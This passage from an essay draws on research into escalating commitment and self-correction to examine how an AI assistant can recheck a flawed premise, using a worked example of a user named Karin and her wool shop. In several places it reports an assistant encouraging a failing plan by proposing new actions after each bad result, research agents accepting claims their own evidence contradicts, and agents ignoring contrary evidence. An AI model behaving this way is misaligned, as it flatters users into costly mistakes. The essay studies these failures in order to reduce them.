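The measure concerns research notes, but the same reasoning could apply to purchases. Suppose Karin's bulk order of wool scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, with a 20% chance that a mistake would come to light in time. The scores average 0.6, and multiplying that by the 80% chance that a mistake would not come to light in time gives a risk of 0.48. A month's trial of a shop site might score 0.3 on all three, with an 80% chance of exposing a mistake, for a risk of 0.06. With a threshold of 0.35, the assistant would recommend the trial but not the bulk order.

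Abaskohi and colleagues tested four models on two sets of 100 research tasks. With DeepRewind, the agents found more of the insights that a good report should contain, a gain of 3.6 percentage points. GPT-5.4, for example, went from 36.5% to 40.3% on one set. The share of correct insights in the agents' reports also rose, by 3.1 points.

The researchers also report 59.1% fewer premature commitments, meaning accepted claims that the agent's own later evidence contradicted. This figure matches the average of three tests that used only GPT-4o. In the most demanding test, they ranked five competing beliefs by plausibility and had the agent start from the least plausible.

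| Starting belief | Premature commitments without DeepRewind | With DeepRewind |
|---|---|---|
| The original claim | 31.7% | 13.1% |
| The most plausible alternative | 24.0% | 8.5% |
| The least plausible alternative | 46.4% | 20.2% |

The poor start made the ordinary agent much worse, and agreeing without good reason could mislead an assistant in a similar way. DeepRewind more than halved the damage by this measure, but a fifth of the claims the agent accepted were still premature.

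In another test, the researchers planted evidence for a claim before the agents began their research. The ordinary agent avoided adopting the claim without independent support in 43.8% of runs, compared with 72.4% for the agent with DeepRewind.

These checks added about five model calls per task, 14% more time and 4% to 7% more text. Researchers have tested whether the agents did better with the predictions of reversibility, but nobody has checked how accurate those predictions are. When the system blocks a claim, a research agent can search the web for more evidence, whereas Karin's assistant would have to persuade her to get it.

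### Helping a person stop

A user may want to carry on even after an assistant corrects itself. In 1992, Simonson and Staw compared six ways to help people stop. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, summarizes the results.

| Technique | Money for the failing project |
|---|---|
| Set minimum targets in advance, and change course if results fall short | Less |
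| Make admitting failure less threatening | Less |
| Judge people by how they make the decision | Less |
| Judge people by how their first investment turned out | More |
| List the advantages and disadvantages of each option | No reduction reported |
| Tell people that their decisions reveal their ability | No reduction reported |

The results for judging people are doubtful. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to repeat them. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments, the second with a stronger version of the technique, and did not find the effect in either. The atlas lists no attempt to repeat the results for advance targets or for making failure less threatening.

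How well targets set in advance work may depend on who sets them. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, a 1997 study by Boulding and colleagues, senior executives tended to stay committed to failing new products. Neither better information nor stopping rules they chose themselves at launch did much to change this. According to Pala and colleagues, the most effective methods were setting a stopping rule for the executives in advance and separating the later decision from the original one.

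This casts doubt on just asking Karin to choose her own limit. An assistant could propose one, such as ten orders from strangers within two months, before she pays for anything, and remind her of it when she reports her sales. This would be easy to try, but no known study has tested whether users would accept such a limit or keep to it.

Having someone else make the later decision also reduced escalation under some conditions in a working organisation (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989). But *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment* notes that outside oversight and divided responsibility take substantial resources and can have other bad effects. Karin has no board of directors to review her decisions, so a friend or a fresh conversation would have to do it.

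Pala and colleagues tested two aids that an assistant could easily provide. They asked business students to imagine they were directors of a supermarket chain who had backed a discount strategy that was now failing. Some students received a list of factors that affected the business, some received a diagram of how those factors influenced each other, and the rest received no help. The students could then invest up to €1 million. They invested an average of €624,000 without help, €489,000 with the list and €433,000 with the diagram.

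The diagram made a statistically significant difference compared with no help, but not compared with the list. The evidence is modest because it covers only 116 students. Still, a short list that included "how many buyers are strangers" might have drawn Karin's attention to the premise.

The wording of a choice matters too. In *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, Feldman and Wong (2018) ran four experiments with 776 people, using a version of Arkes and Blumer's radar project in which only half of the budget had been spent. Some participants had to act to continue the project, while others had to act to stop it. In two of the experiments, a third group read a neutral version. Everyone rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 100.

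| Experiment | Continuing is the action | Stopping is the action | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2 | 39.8 | Not tested |
| 2 | 53.5 | 45.0 | Not tested |
| 3 | 49.5 | 38.9 | 41.8 |
| 4, after imagining the outcomes | 54.3 | 44.0 | 46.8 |

Overall, people were 0.37 standard deviations more willing to continue when continuing was the action than when stopping was. Feldman and Wong suggest that bad news makes people want to do something, whatever it is. But the versions differed in more than wording, because the company had already approved the whole budget in the version where stopping was the action.

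People were not clearly less willing to continue when stopping was described as an action than when the wording was neutral. An assistant should therefore avoid making continuing sound like the only active choice. Karin's assistant made it sound that way by answering every disappointing report with something new to do.

None of these experiments used an AI assistant, and no known study has had one deliver these techniques to users. The AI methods improved task scores or shortened recovery, but they were tested with simulated users or no users at all. Only the techniques tested on people changed people's choices, mostly in decisions about imaginary projects.

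### When rechecking does harm

An assistant that re-examined every premise would be slow and tiresome, and it might also abandon good advice. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues measured this risk by asking five models to reconsider their answers without any new information.

Rechecking usually helped, most of all on logic puzzles in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check, and rechecking removed about two thirds of the errors. It turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of puzzles.

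The results were worse where checking was harder. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Only 35% had been right at first, so it lost more than a third of its correct answers. In Codenames, a game in which players give one-word clues, it changed about 99% of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved at the game.

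Rechecking tended to help more on kinds of reasoning question where answers were easier to verify or needed more reasoning. On questions with neither feature, such as film recommendations, it helped little or did harm. Advice about a new shop is also hard to verify by thinking again.

The objection is therefore a good argument against constant rechecking but a weaker one against checks at chosen moments. For example, Loci did best at Twenty Questions when it asked only about moderately suspect records.

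Contrary evidence could trigger a check, but the assistant has to recognise it. The agents in Wang and colleagues' failed runs usually received such evidence and did not act on it. Karin's remark that her buyers were mostly people she knew is also easier to miss than a rejected flight.

Rising stakes are easier to notice. An assistant could recheck the premise whenever the next payment is larger than any before it, but not when the user asks for help with a caption. In the shop calculation, this rule would prompt a check before the photographs, the advertising and the wool. Just before the advertising, knowing demand for certain would be worth up to 0.4 × (60,000 − 32,000) = 11,200 to Karin, far more than the trouble of answering a question or running a small market test.

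The check would have to bring in new facts, because asking the model to reconsider could just replace one guess with another. It would also have to come before the advertising, because buying the wool can be the right choice afterward.
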